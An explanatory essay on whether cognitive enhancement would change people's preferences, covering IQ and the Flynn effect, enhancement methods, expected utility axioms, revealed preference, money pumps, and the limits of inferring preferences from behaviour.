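# Does cognitive enhancement change human preferences, and can preference be formalised?

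## What intelligence, preference and enhancement mean here

Cognitive enhancement is any intervention that raises a person's ability to reason, learn or remember. Schools have done this for centuries, and researchers have proposed much larger steps, from choosing embryos by their genes to uploading, which means running a detailed computer model of a particular person's brain. The usual argument for enhancement assumes that people's wants stay fixed and that enhancement helps people satisfy them. But an intervention that changes how someone thinks might also change what they want, and then it is unclear whether to judge the intervention by the old wants or the new ones. Psychologists have measured intelligence for over a century. Decision theory (the mathematical study of choice), economics and moral philosophy address what a preference is and when two minds share one.

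A June 2009 exchange on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence, covers much of the disagreement. In *Intelligence enhancement as existential risk mitigation*, Roko (2009) argued that raising IQ across the population would lower existential risk, the risk of a catastrophe that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. One commenter said it is hard to raise intelligence "without wreaking some of the values", because the brain "isn't designed for upgrade", and compared the attempt to changing someone's emotions. A second replied that a gain of one standard deviation of IQ, about 15 points, would not have this effect, and that nobody was talking about "superintelligent Jupiter brains". A third expected even ten points to change values, "however defined", significantly, and thought this would probably be a good thing.

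None of them offered evidence, and they may not have been disagreeing about the same thing. The first seems to have feared damage to delicate machinery. The third may only have meant that smarter people would form better opinions.

The debate has since turned to what cleverer people would do. In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, tsvibt (2025), who works on human intelligence amplification (HIA), describes having always assumed it was good until several people asked whether it would just produce more smart people to build dangerous AI. A companion post, *HIA and X-risk part 2* (2026), collects the reasons for thinking it might. The answer depends partly on what those people would want.

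### Intelligence

An IQ score shows where a person stands relative to other people. Test makers scale raw marks so that the average is 100 and, on most tests, the standard deviation is 15. A ten-point gain therefore moves an average person above roughly three quarters of the population, which is why the third commenter called ten points a very large change.

Because the scale is relative, it can hide change over time. Learning and the Brain's *James Flynn Changed the Way We Think about Intelligence* explains that testers redo the conversion about every ten years to keep the average at 100, while raw marks have risen. James Flynn, a political scientist in New Zealand, drew attention to the rise in the 1980s. Americans gained about 22 points between 1932 and 2002, according to Oxford Martin School's *Too Smart for Our Own Good*. That is more than either figure in the 2009 exchange, so if the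 scores reflect a real rise in intelligence, Americans have already undergone a larger enhancement than the one the commenters were arguing about, through ordinary historical change. Flynn doubted that the scores do reflect this. Smithsonian magazine's *Are You Smarter Than Your Grandfather?*, which answers "Probably Not", quotes him as writing that either people today are far brighter than their parents or IQ tests are sometimes poor measures of intelligence.

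In the broader sense, intelligence is the ability to solve problems, including unfamiliar ones with no written method. tsvibt's *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024) treats IQ as a very imperfect stand-in for this ability, useful because psychologists can measure it. Nearly all the evidence about intelligence and preferences concerns IQ, but the arguments about radical enhancement concern the broader ability, and findings about one may not apply to the other.

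IQ also leaves out much of what people admire in a mind. A high scorer may be unkind, unable to stick to a plan, or foolish about which problems are worth solving. An intelligence researcher interviewed in The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, said that empathy, character and self-control sometimes predict success in business and in school better than IQ does. The philosophers Julian Savulescu and Ingmar Persson propose moral enhancement as a separate project, to avert the dangers they see in making people cleverer. Their proposal makes sense only if becoming cleverer doesn't automatically make people kinder. Self-control is harder to separate from preference. A man who means to save but spends his wages every Friday would choose differently if he had more self-control, though he would still want the same things.

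People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the common factor *g*, for general intelligence. Flynn, in *Beyond the Flynn Effect*, a lecture at Cambridge, compared it to athletics. At any one time, a good athlete will beat an average one at the 100 metres, the hurdles and the high jump. But results in all three need not improve together over the decades, because social priorities shift and people may put their training into one event. Similarly, if high scorers today are, say, more patient than low scorers, it does not follow that raising a person's score would make that person more patient.

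### Preference

A preference is a person's ranking of one option or outcome above another. Some preferences are final, meaning that the person wants the thing for its own sake, as a mother wants her son to be well. People in this debate usually mean final preferences when they say "values". Other preferences are derived, meaning that the person wants the thing because they believe it leads to something else they want. The same mother wants her son to have antibiotics because she thinks he has a bacterial infection. When the doctor tells her it is a virus, she stops wanting the antibiotics but still wants him to be well.

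Several other states of mind look like preferences from outside:

- A mood colours everything for a while and passes. After a bad night she wants nobody to speak to her, and by lunchtime she is glad of company.
- A habit can run without any ranking behind it. In the first week of a new job she drives towards the old office.
- A moral belief is a judgement about what is right, and it may fail to move her. She thinks it wrong to eat meat and orders the lamb.

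The last case is contested. An economist who infers preferences from choices would say that she prefers the lamb. Some philosophers count a sincere judgement that one thing is better than another as a preference, so they would say that she has two conflicting preferences. This matters for enhancement. If a treatment made her dinners match her moral beliefs, the economist would say it had changed her preferences, while these philosophers would say it had only resolved a conflict between preferences she already had.

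People can't always tell whether one of their preferences is final or derived. Someone who began saving money to be safe may end up wanting money for itself, without noticing the change.

### Kinds of enhancement

The methods' effects vary enormously in size. tsvibt sets the goal at seven standard deviations above the mean, a level expected in about one person in a trillion, and labels the overview's summary table "made-up numbers". The estimates come from an advocate of enhancement, though one who is scathing about most of the options.

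Schooling has the longest record of any enhancement method. It adds knowledge and ways of thinking through ordinary learning, and each extra year raises test scores by a few points. Writing, mathematical proof and search engines are tools that also improve thinking without direct intervention in the brain.

Drugs such as caffeine and modafinil also act on the brain, changing its chemistry for some hours. In the 2009 discussion, one commenter who had tried several reported that modafinil relieved some of the sluggishness of fatigue but did little for a rested mind. Another objected that there was no evidence that any pill could raise the average person's IQ by ten points. Fifteen years later, tsvibt still dismissed such drugs as "weaksauce". tsvibt was only slightly more positive about magnetic stimulation, which sends pulses through the skull to alter activity in the tissue beneath. tsvibt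 guessed that it might remove inhibitions or jolt someone out of an unhelpful state, but probably would not raise the best thinking the person is capable of. If that is right, stimulation might affect what people feel like doing more than how well they reason.

Embryo selection is newer, and companies already sell it. Parents who conceive by IVF choose among their embryos using a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of many genetic variants. By tsvibt's figures, scores available in 2024 accounted for a little over a ninth of the variation in IQ. The correlation between score and IQ is the square root of that share, about one third, so a score one standard deviation higher predicts an IQ about five points higher, or a third of a standard deviation. Picking the top scorer of ten embryos gains about one and a half standard deviations on the score, for an expected gain of seven or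 eight IQ points. The gain is smaller in practice because embryos with the same parents differ less than strangers do.

The 50 points that tsvibt hopes for would take ten standard deviations of selection, which would require biologists to edit cells or breed them through many rounds in the laboratory. Nobody yet knows how to give such a cell the chemical marks on its DNA that a healthy embryo needs. The results would also come slowly, because a child born today will not be a working researcher for 20 to 25 years, as a commenter on *New cause area: human intelligence amplification* (2026) pointed out.

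Selection differs from the other methods because an embryo has no preferences to alter, and this matters more here than the size of selection's effect. One can only ask whether the person who is born will want different things from the person who would otherwise have been born. Editing the genes of an adult's brain cells would again raise the question of whether enhancement changes an existing person's preferences, but it remains speculative. tsvibt optimistically puts its ceiling at two or three standard deviations, because by adulthood many genes are no longer active and the brain's best periods for learning have passed, and because many cells would not receive the edits. Separately, the editing tools damage DNA.

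Brain implants exist as experimental and medical devices, but their use for enhancement is speculative. According to tsvibt, current implants make fewer than ten thousand connections with the brain, a large effect on problem-solving would probably take more than a million, and today's electrodes kill more neurons than they record from. Uploading is further off, because neuroscientists have some understanding of what a neuron does within a second but very little of the slower changes that thinking depends on. Uploading is also the method that tsvibt fears is most likely to cause value drift, a change in final preferences that the person did not choose and might not endorse.

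Apart from long schooling, the enhancements available in 2026 deliver at best about the ten points discussed in the 2009 exchange, and the larger changes are all proposals.

The first commenter's reason for pessimism applies to all of them, and tsvibt states it more carefully as Algernon's law. If evolution could have made some change to the human brain and did not, the change probably brought no net gain in surviving descendants. An easy boost to intelligence should therefore have a hidden cost. Some of these costs may matter less today. For example, a brain that burns more energy was a serious burden when food was scarce but is barely one now. The law also concerns surviving descendants rather than values, so the hidden cost might be something nobody minds losing, or it might be affection for one's children. Algernon's law is a good reason to look for side effects, which may or may not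 include changes in preferences.

### Four things that "changed preferences" can mean

Suppose a man gives up meat after an enhancement. His friends say the enhancement changed what he wants, which could describe any of four events.

He may have learned how much a pig can suffer. He always minded suffering, so his choice follows from the new belief. In that case, only a derived preference has changed, and his earlier self would probably have agreed if given the same facts.

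Or he may have become more consistent. He used to rank the animal's life above the meal when he read the newspaper at breakfast, and below it at dinner. Now he keeps to one ranking. Decision theorists care about this because only a consistent ranking can have a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to outcomes he likes better. But consistency doesn't determine which ranking he settles on. He could also have become consistent by ceasing to feel anything when he read the newspaper.

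The first commenter feared a change in final preferences. In this case, the man did not care about animals before and now cares about them for their own sake, and no fact or argument accounts for the change. It would be the same kind of change if he stopped caring about his children, though most people would find that harder to accept.

Finally, he may come to care about some feature of animal minds that he previously lacked the concept to think about. Hot Air's *The case for radically enhancing humanity* (2018) suggests that people may be able to recognise some threats only through a theory that requires a concept no unenhanced human can grasp. The same should be true of preferences. Scientific American's *Can We Keep Getting Smarter?* has a more everyday example. The psychologist Ainsley Mitchum recalls telling his grandmother to "hit the start button" on her computer and watching her bang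 the mouse against the screen. He adds that she was not unintelligent, but had grown up without buttons of that sort. She could hardly have had a preference about where they should go. When a concept is truly new, the earlier self has no ranking that involves it, and so can neither endorse the later preference nor object to it.

Behaviour alone rarely shows which of the four has happened. The Oxford Martin School notes that as IQ rose, the average number of international conflicts at a time fell from six in the 1950s to fewer than one in the 2000s, and takes this as a sign that cleverer populations do not inevitably become more violent. The trend gives some support to that narrow claim, though much else changed over the same decades. Even if rising intelligence did help, the decline doesn't show whether people came to care more about foreigners or worked out that wars are seldom worthwhile.

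## How preference is formalised, and what the formalism leaves out

The formal theory of preference grew largely out of behaviour, which is ambiguous but can be observed. At the start of the twentieth century, some economists, the ordinalists, doubted that anyone could measure strength of desire. They reasoned that if a man picks tea over coffee and coffee over milk, we can rank the three drinks for him, but we can't tell from his choices whether he likes tea twice as much as coffee. According to the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, Frank Ramsey found a way to measure strength of desire in 1926, and John von Neumann, who rediscovered it, published a simpler version with Oskar Morgenstern in 1944. They used choices between gambles, measuring how much someone wants a thing by the risk they will take to get it.

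### The four axioms

In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory a person ranks lotteries. A lottery is any option that leads to given outcomes with known probabilities, and a sure thing counts as a lottery with one prize. Write A ≽ B when she likes A at least as much as B, and A ~ B when she is indifferent. Write pA + (1 − p)C for the lottery that yields A with probability p and otherwise C. The theory has four axioms:

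- Completeness: she can compare any two lotteries. Either A ≽ B or B ≽ A, and if both hold she is indifferent.
- Transitivity: her comparisons line up. If A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
- Continuity: she will trade quality against odds. If A ≽ B and B ≽ C, there is some probability p at which B ~ pA + (1 − p)C.
- Independence: whatever two lotteries have in common makes no difference. For any C and any p above 0, A ≽ B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C.

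The first two together mean that she can put everything in one order, perhaps with ties. Continuity excludes disasters so bad that no odds could make them worth risking. Many people object that they would accept no chance of death, however small, for ten dollars. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) replies that the same people would cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill. Independence is the axiom that people most famously break, though it sounds harmless. If she prefers tea to coffee, she should also prefer a coin toss for tea or nothing to a coin toss for coffee or nothing.

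Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that her preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if some utility function u represents them, in the sense that

A ≽ B exactly when EU(A) ≥ EU(B), where EU(L) = p₁u(O₁) + p₂u(O₂) + …

Here O₁, O₂ and so on are the possible outcomes of lottery L, and p₁, p₂ and so on are their probabilities. EU is the expected utility, the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities.

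The proof constructs the utilities from her preferences. Her best outcome has utility 1 and her worst has utility 0. By continuity, she is indifferent between any outcome in between and some lottery over the best and worst, and the chance of the best in that lottery is the outcome's utility. By independence, she is also indifferent to replacing each prize in a complicated lottery with its matching lottery. Every lottery then reduces to a single overall chance of the best outcome, and she prefers the larger chance. This last step also assumes that she cares only about the final odds, not whether they come from one draw or two. The overall chance is the lottery's expected utility, which the proof does not require her to calculate.

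### What the numbers mean

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has an example with three holidays. Someone likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, and she is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1, Bangkok must have utility 3/4. The 0 and the 1 are arbitrary. If Amsterdam has utility 1 and Cardiff has utility 5 instead, Bangkok has utility 4, which is still three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff.

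In general, if u represents her preferences, so does a·u + b for any positive a and any b. Since probabilities add up to 1, every lottery's expected utility changes from EU to a·EU + b, and the order of the lotteries stays the same. Only changes of this form always preserve that order. Squaring the first set of numbers keeps the holidays in order but lowers Bangkok's utility to 9/16, so the lottery, still at 3/4, now ranks above it, although she told us that she was indifferent. Utility in this sense resembles temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. The zero and the size of a degree are conventions, so "twice as hot" has no meaning, but it is meaningful to say that one gap is three times as large as another.

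Utility functions therefore don't measure how strongly a person wants things overall. Two people may rank every possible lottery the same way even though one is thrilled by Cardiff and the other finds it merely the least bad option. The same should hold for one person at two times. If a drug doubled the intensity of all her desires without changing any of her rankings, the same utility function would still represent her preferences, and on this theory they would not have changed. Comparing her utilities before and after the drug would require a further assumption.

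Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given, as in a raffle. In 1954, Leonard Savage derived them from preferences, along with utilities. In his theory a person ranks acts, each of which has an outcome for every possible state of the world. Going out without an umbrella, for instance, leads to a miserable walk if it rains and a comfortable one if it does not. Suppose a person can bet on a coin landing heads or tails, for the same prize. If she prefers the bet on heads, and does not care how the coin lands for its own sake, she must think heads more likely. Savage showed that when preferences over a rich enough set of acts obey six axioms, they determine exactly one probability function, along with a utility function that is again unique up to scale and zero. So the mother who stops wanting antibiotics once the doctor says "virus" has changed her probabilities but kept her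 utilities, which expresses the distinction between derived and final preferences mathematically.

However, the set of acts must be rich enough to include impossible ones, such as an act that leads to "I drink lemonade in hot weather" in the state where the weather is cold. Richard Jeffrey's later theory avoids impossible acts, but it allows the same preferences to fit two sets of beliefs that disagree even about which of two events is more likely. How cleanly we can separate preferences into beliefs and desires therefore depends on how many comparisons involving impossible acts we are willing to ask people to make.

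### Reading preferences from purchases

Economists usually have data on what people buy, but not on how they choose between lotteries. In 1938, Paul Samuelson proposed inferring preferences from purchases alone. If someone buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, she has revealed that she likes the first at least as much. Economists call a preference inferred this way a revealed preference.

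Suppose an apple costs £2 and an orange £1, and a shopper buys three apples and one orange. The next week the prices are swapped, and he buys one apple and three oranges.

| | Cost of 3 apples, 1 orange | Cost of 1 apple, 3 oranges | He buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1: apples £2, oranges £1 | £7 | £5 | 3 apples, 1 orange |
| Week 2: apples £1, oranges £2 | £5 | £7 | 1 apple, 3 oranges |

Each week he spends £7 and passes over the other week's basket, which would have cost £5. In week 1 he could have bought two apples and three oranges for his £7, so he must like the basket he chose at least as much. If he always prefers more fruit, he prefers two apples and three oranges to the one apple and three oranges he bought in week 2. So he prefers the first week's basket to the second week's. The same reasoning with the prices reversed shows that he prefers the second week's basket to the first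 week's. No utility function that rises with quantity can represent these choices, because it would have to give each basket a higher number than the other.

Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that some utility function that rises with quantity fits a finite list of purchases if and only if the list contains no contradictions of this kind, including longer ones that run through many baskets. He later proposed an index of how serious the contradictions are. To calculate it, we suppose that the shopper had only a fraction e of his budget, and count a basket as rejected only if he could have bought it with that smaller sum. The index is the largest e at which the contradictions disappear. Here the budget was £7 and the rejected basket always cost £5, so the contradiction remains while 7e is more than 5 and disappears when e falls to 5/7, or about 0.71. Roughly speaking, he behaves as though he wasted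 up to 29% of his money. A perfectly consistent shopper scores 1. Experimenters have since used the index to score real choosers.

But he may not be confused. He bought more of whichever fruit cost more, perhaps because he takes a high price as a sign of quality. In that case he has a steady preference for good fruit and a belief about prices. Or he may have come to like apples less during the week. From two purchases alone, an observer can't tell whether his tastes changed or were inconsistent all along. An enhancement researcher who pools choices from before and after a treatment will therefore record a change in preference as a fall in consistency.

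There are other gaps between choosing and preferring. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes someone who takes an apple over a banana because he wrongly thinks the banana is made of wax. Someone who is indifferent between two options still has to pick one. Most of the comparisons that fix a utility function are ones nobody will ever face. Someone might want peace in Syria and also want to play the piano, but nobody is offered a lottery between the two. Anyone who did receive such an offer would learn something very surprising about the world, and might base their choice on that. Most philosophers therefore treat a preference as a judgement that explains choices, and the choices as evidence for it.

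### How people measure up

Completeness fails in ordinary life. Many of us have no ranking between two more people learning to read and two more people reaching the age of sixty, which is different from being indifferent. For example, a woman may be unable to decide between a post as a doctor and one as a musician. If she were indifferent, an extra £100 a year for the musician's post would settle the choice, but usually it doesn't.

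Theorists can represent a person who leaves some pairs of options unranked by giving her a set of utility functions and saying that she prefers one option to another only when every function in the set ranks it higher. Jeffrey required only that she could fill the gaps in her ranking without contradicting herself. On that view, much of what looks like changed preference after an enhancement might be her ranking pairs that she had left unranked before.

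People's preferences can also be circular, as Amos Tversky reported in 1969 of some students choosing between gambles. When two gambles had nearly the same odds, the students chose the one with the bigger prize. A series of these choices led them to a gamble with much worse odds, but they preferred the first gamble to that one. Maurice, a character invented by the philosopher John Broome, has a reason for each of his circular preferences. He prefers Rome to the mountains because the mountains frighten him, staying at home to Rome because sightseeing bores him, and the mountains to staying at home because it would be cowardly to stay.

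One can defend Maurice by describing his options more finely. Staying at home is restful when the alternative was Rome, but shameful when it was the mountains. These are different outcomes, and when they are listed separately his preferences are not circular. I think this is right about Maurice, but the same defence would work for anyone whose preferences seem circular.

In a summary of work on inconsistent preferences, niplav (2023) points out that if options are entire histories of the world, every possible behaviour is consistent with maximising some expected utility. The axioms constrain behaviour only once someone has decided which differences between outcomes may count.

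Maurice Allais found the best-known failure of independence in the early 1950s. A version of it uses a hundred numbered tickets and two separate choices:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice: risky | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| First choice: safe | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| Second choice: risky | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| Second choice: safe | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

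Many people take the safe option in the first choice and the risky one in the second. Within each choice, tickets 35 to 100 pay the same whichever option one picks, so by independence they should not affect the preference. Without those tickets, the two choices are identical. Yet the first preference requires 0.34u($2,400) to be greater than 0.33u($2,500) + 0.01u($0), and the second requires it to be smaller.

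Whether this is a mistake is disputed. People who choose this way often explain that winning nothing feels worse when they could have had $2,400 for certain. Some theorists count that regret as part of the outcome. Others, such as Lara Buchak, have built theories in which a rational person may give extra weight to the worst possible outcomes. When Paul Slovic and Tversky put the problem to people in 1974, the participants disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. So if enhanced people obeyed independence more often, it would not be obvious that they had corrected an error.

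Framing effects undermine the axioms' assumption that people rank outcomes rather than descriptions of outcomes. In 1981 Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that threatened 600 lives, and described the same programmes in two ways. When the first programme was described as saving 200 people for certain, 72% preferred it to a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When it was described as resulting in 400 certain deaths, 78% preferred the gamble.

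People may form some preferences only when asked about them. Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec had students write down the last digits of their social security numbers before bidding on wine, chocolates and other goods. Students with higher digits bid more, yet almost everyone bid more for the better of two wines. Their bids were consistent with one another even though an irrelevant number had influenced the overall level. Consistent answers on a test are therefore weak evidence that someone had settled preferences before taking it.

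### Money pumps and repairs

The usual argument for obeying the axioms is that someone who breaks them can be made to lose money. Suppose Maurice prefers Rome to the mountains, a quiet week at home to Rome, and the mountains to home. He swaps a ticket to the mountains for a ticket to Rome, swaps that for the week at home, and then pays a small sum to get the mountains ticket back. He now has what he started with and less money, and a trader can repeat the cycle. Decision theorists call this a money pump. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) claims to give compelling arguments of this kind for completeness, transitivity and independence, and something weaker for continuity.

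Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, notes that philosophers have disputed both that a trader could exploit someone with intransitive preferences and that being exploitable makes that person irrational. The classic money pump argument also covers only cycles of strict preference. Someone who is indifferent between A and B and between B and C, yet prefers A to C, also violates transitivity, but a more elaborate argument is needed to cover this case.

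The first step is doubtful because Maurice can see what is happening. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* objects that the standard pump works only on someone who treats each trade as if it were the last. If Maurice looked at the whole series in advance, he would see that he ends up with the same ticket and less money, and he could decline to begin. Avoiding the pump is easier still for people with gaps in their rankings. The woman with two job offers might swap the musician's post for the doctor's, and then the doctor's for the musician's at lower pay, since she has no preference against either swap. To avoid this loss, she only needs to remember what she gave up and refuse anything worse. Gustafsson argues against the view that a rational person may stick to such a policy when a later choice tempts her away, but the question is disputed.

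Others object that people overstate what the mathematics proves. The essay *There are no coherence theorems* points to the related Dutch book arguments, which show that someone whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability will accept bets that together guarantee a loss. These arguments constrain beliefs, not preferences. Money pumps give people with circular preferences a practical reason to be careful around traders. They give a much weaker reason to fill in every gap in their preferences, and they don't show which ranking in a circle should be dropped.

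*Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences*, the longer study behind niplav's summary, treats making a person's preferences consistent as a problem about diagrams. Each option is a dot, and in each pair an arrow points from the preferred option to the other. The aim is to find the complete, circle-free ranking that requires adding or removing the fewest arrows, so that the person gives up as few of their existing judgements as possible.

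Maurice's diagram is a triangle, and reversing any one of its three arrows breaks the circle. One reversal ranks home first, then Rome, then the mountains. The other two are equally small changes, but one puts Rome first and the other puts the mountains first. A faster method, HodgeRank, gives every option a score so that the differences between scores match the arrows as closely as possible. It scores Maurice's three options equally, so his preferences become consistent, but he is now indifferent between the options.

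This kind of ambiguity is normal. Across all possible diagrams with five options, including those with missing arrows, an average of more than nine repairs tie for smallest. In a sample of diagrams with seven options, the average is about 36, and fewer than 4% have a single smallest repair. Finding the smallest repairs also becomes impractical as the number of options grows, because the problem is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows a method that stays fast on large cases. A smallest repair can also overturn rankings within a group of options that the person had ranked consistently. These figures overstate the ambiguity for real people, whose preferences are more consistent than random diagrams. Still, if a treatment made someone's preferences consistent, there would often be several possible results equally close to his original preferences.

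### Separating wants from mistakes

Counting arrows gives every judgement equal weight as evidence. But if Maurice's fear of the mountains rests on a false belief about avalanches, the arrow based on that fear is the one to reverse. So it would help to know which choices express what a person wants and which are errors.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone cannot establish what a person prefers. They were studying machines that learn what people want by watching them, but the result applies to any observer. They modelled a person as a reward function R, which scores outcomes by how much she wants them, and a planner p, which turns R into behaviour and contains all her skills and biases. The observer sees only her behaviour, p(R), and has to infer both p and R from it.

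Take a woman who carries an umbrella whenever it rains. The natural reading is that she wants to stay dry and plans sensibly. But others fit just as well:

| What she wants | How she plans | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| To stay dry (R: dry 1, wet 0) | Picks the highest score | Takes the umbrella |
| To get wet (−R: dry −1, wet 0) | Picks the lowest score | Takes the umbrella |
| Nothing (every score 0) | Follows a fixed routine | Takes the umbrella |
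| To do exactly what she does | Picks the highest score | Takes the umbrella |

In the second row she wants the opposite and is perfectly bad at getting it. Any planner p has a negative, −p, which treats a reward R as p would treat −R. The two minus signs cancel, so −p applied to −R gives the same behaviour as p applied to R. More observation does not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what she would do in every situation, and the readings still fit her behaviour equally well.

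Scientists often break ties by choosing the simplest theory, but surprisingly this fails too. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given description. Adding two minus signs takes almost no extra code, so the explanation that the woman wants to get wet is about as simple as the explanation that she wants to stay dry. The last two rows are among the simplest, since they only record her behaviour and add a trivial explanation. A realistic account is probably longer, because it has to specify her biases in detail. It would have to explain, for instance, why an irrelevant number shifts people's bids for chocolate more than for wine. This part of the argument is informal but persuasive.

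An observer needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions to break the tie. These are assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as reasoning well. One candidate is that people's choices tend to get them what they want, at least when the choice is easy. This rules out the woman who plans backwards, but not the woman who wants to do exactly what she does and therefore never makes a mistake. An observer could exclude her by assuming that a choice was probably an error if the person sincerely regrets it without having learned anything new about how things turned out. People constantly make such assumptions about each other and largely agree on them, which is why they take the woman with the umbrella to want to stay dry.

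But the agreement probably depends on people having similar minds, so enhancement could weaken it. Suppose a man drinks less after his memory and reasoning improve. His friends would normally judge whether he had gained self-control or lost his taste for alcohol by imagining what they would have felt in his place. That method becomes less reliable as his mind becomes less like theirs.

Economists met the same difficulty when they tried to judge policies for people who make predictable mistakes. In 2009, Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed separating the options in a choice from circumstances that should not affect their merits, such as the wording or order of a menu. One option counts as better than another only if the person never chooses the other when both are available, under any wording or order. In the disease problem, people whose answer depends on the wording have no ranking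 of the two programmes. The method exposes such conflicts, but it can leave few options ranked when circumstances sway people a lot.

Bernheim and Rangel therefore allow an economist to discard some choices before inferring preferences from the rest. Their example is the American visitor to London who looks left, sees nothing and steps in front of a car coming from the right. He misperceived his options, so the economist can discard that choice rather than conclude that he preferred the accident. The approach works well here because the error is one of fact, and the visitor himself would call it a mistake.

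In 2016, Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden objected to the wider project of which this is part. Many behavioural economists write as if each person contained a rational agent with consistent preferences, and removing psychological distortions would reveal what the person truly wants. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden see no reason to believe that such an agent exists. They imagine Joe, who chooses cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is at the front of the counter, and SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but unlimited attention, memory and self-control. SuperReasoner's choice might also depend on the display, because he might feel more like cake when he sees it first. That feeling is not an error of reasoning, so better reasoning would not necessarily remove it.

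SuperReasoner is in effect an enhanced Joe, and the example counts against expecting enhancement to uncover true preferences that were there all along. Some choices do still rest on mistakes. The visitor in London was wrong about the traffic, and correcting him requires no theory of an inner agent. The objection applies when a person has the facts right and his wants still shift with the surroundings. An economist who then picks one of Joe's desserts as the real preference has made the choice for him.

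### What the axioms leave open

The axioms constrain how a person's preferences fit together at one time, but they contain no reasons for having those preferences. Someone who satisfied every axiom and never made a mistake could still want anything. A man might prefer a day of toothache to a day without it, and as long as he ranks lotteries consistently with that preference, a utility function can represent his preferences. A utility function can also represent the preferences of a father who cares about his children, and those of the same father if he stops caring.

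The axioms of expected utility theory also do not govern how final preferences may change. The standard rule for changing beliefs is conditionalisation. When a person becomes certain of some fact, she should adopt the probabilities she previously assigned on the supposition that it was true. Expected utility theory has no matching rule for utilities. Before Ulysses reaches the Sirens, he wants to hear them and sail home. He foresees that their song will make him want to stay on the island for good, so he has the crew tie him to the mast. Decision theory can explain why this plan is sensible, given what he wants when he makes it. But his preferences may satisfy the axioms just as well once he hears the song, and the axioms provide no grounds for favouring his earlier preferences over his later ones.

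## Changed beliefs, changed preferences and new concepts

Suppose Nora chooses between tea and coffee each morning and suspects that coffee is bad for her heart. Tea is worth 6 to her, harmless coffee 10 and harmful coffee 0. She puts the chance of harm at 0.8, so coffee has an expected utility of 2 and she drinks tea. Then she undergoes cognitive enhancement and starts drinking coffee.

She may have read the medical evidence more carefully and lowered her estimate of the chance of harm to 0.1. Or she may hold the same beliefs but mind the harm less, so that even harmful coffee is now worth 7 to her.

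| | Chance of harm | Harmless coffee | Harmful coffee | Expected utility of coffee | Tea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.8 | 10 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| After, if her beliefs changed | 0.1 | 10 | 0 | 9 | 6 |
| After, if her preferences changed | 0.8 | 10 | 7 | 7.6 | 6 |

Nora would have switched to coffee if she had put the chance of harm anywhere below 0.4, or if she had valued harmful coffee at anything above 5. We can't tell from her breakfasts which of these happened, but we might be able to tell from one more choice. She could be offered tea or a coffee that she knows is harmful. If only her beliefs changed, she will take the tea, because she values it at 6 and harmful coffee at 0. If she minds the harm less, she will take the coffee, because she now values it at 7. This test assumes that she trusts the offer and chooses sensibly, since choices alone cannot establish what a person wants.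 The two explanations still differ in substance, because the earlier Nora, given the later Nora's evidence, would object to the switch only if her preferences had changed.

### The case for stable tastes

Many economists would look for a change in Nora's information or circumstances before considering a change in her tastes. Stigler and Becker (1977) turned this habit into a general hypothesis in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* ("there is no disputing about tastes"). They take the title to mean that nobody argues about tastes because, like the Rocky Mountains, tastes will be there next year and are the same for everyone. Most people take it as advice to stop arguing once a disagreement comes down to taste. On Stigler and Becker's reading, when behaviour changes, an economist should keep looking for a change in prices or incomes.

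The hypothesis is more plausible than it sounds, because Stigler and Becker use "price" very broadly. In their theory, households buy goods only to combine them with time and skill to produce the things they want, such as the enjoyment of music. The price of that enjoyment is whatever the household gives up to produce a little more of it.

The Victorian economist Alfred Marshall observed that the more good music a man hears, the stronger his taste for it is likely to become. Stigler and Becker reply that the man's taste stays the same while he gets better at listening. Suppose a novice needs an hour of Bach to get the enjoyment that a practised listener gets in fifteen minutes. With practice, the novice needs less time for the same enjoyment, so he chooses to have more of it. Schooling has the same effect if it helps people to follow the music. Stigler and Becker use this to explain why educated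 people listen to more "good" music, which they define as music that educated people like.

Each dose of heroin, by contrast, reduces the user's capacity for euphoria, so the next bit of euphoria takes more heroin. If he is unwilling to go without, he takes more and more heroin while enjoying it less and less. According to the theory, a tax should reduce a harmful addiction only slightly, but a beneficial one, such as concert-going, by much more.

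On this view, cognitive enhancement would change people's behaviour a great deal without changing their tastes. A man who takes up chess after his memory improves may have the same tastes as before but get more out of an hour of play.

Stigler and Becker admit that they cannot prove the hypothesis directly, and ask readers to judge it by how well it explains behaviour. It is a reasonable research strategy, but its success in explaining behaviour is weak evidence that tastes are stable, because an economist who is free to add unobserved wants can explain almost anything. Stigler and Becker, for example, explain changing fashions by a constant desire for social distinction. The rival explanation of heroin addiction, that the drug changes tastes, also has independent support, since heroin acts on the brain and what people want depends on their brains. Drugs, implants and gene edits intended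 to raise intelligence also act on the brain, so it would be rash to assume that they leave tastes unchanged.

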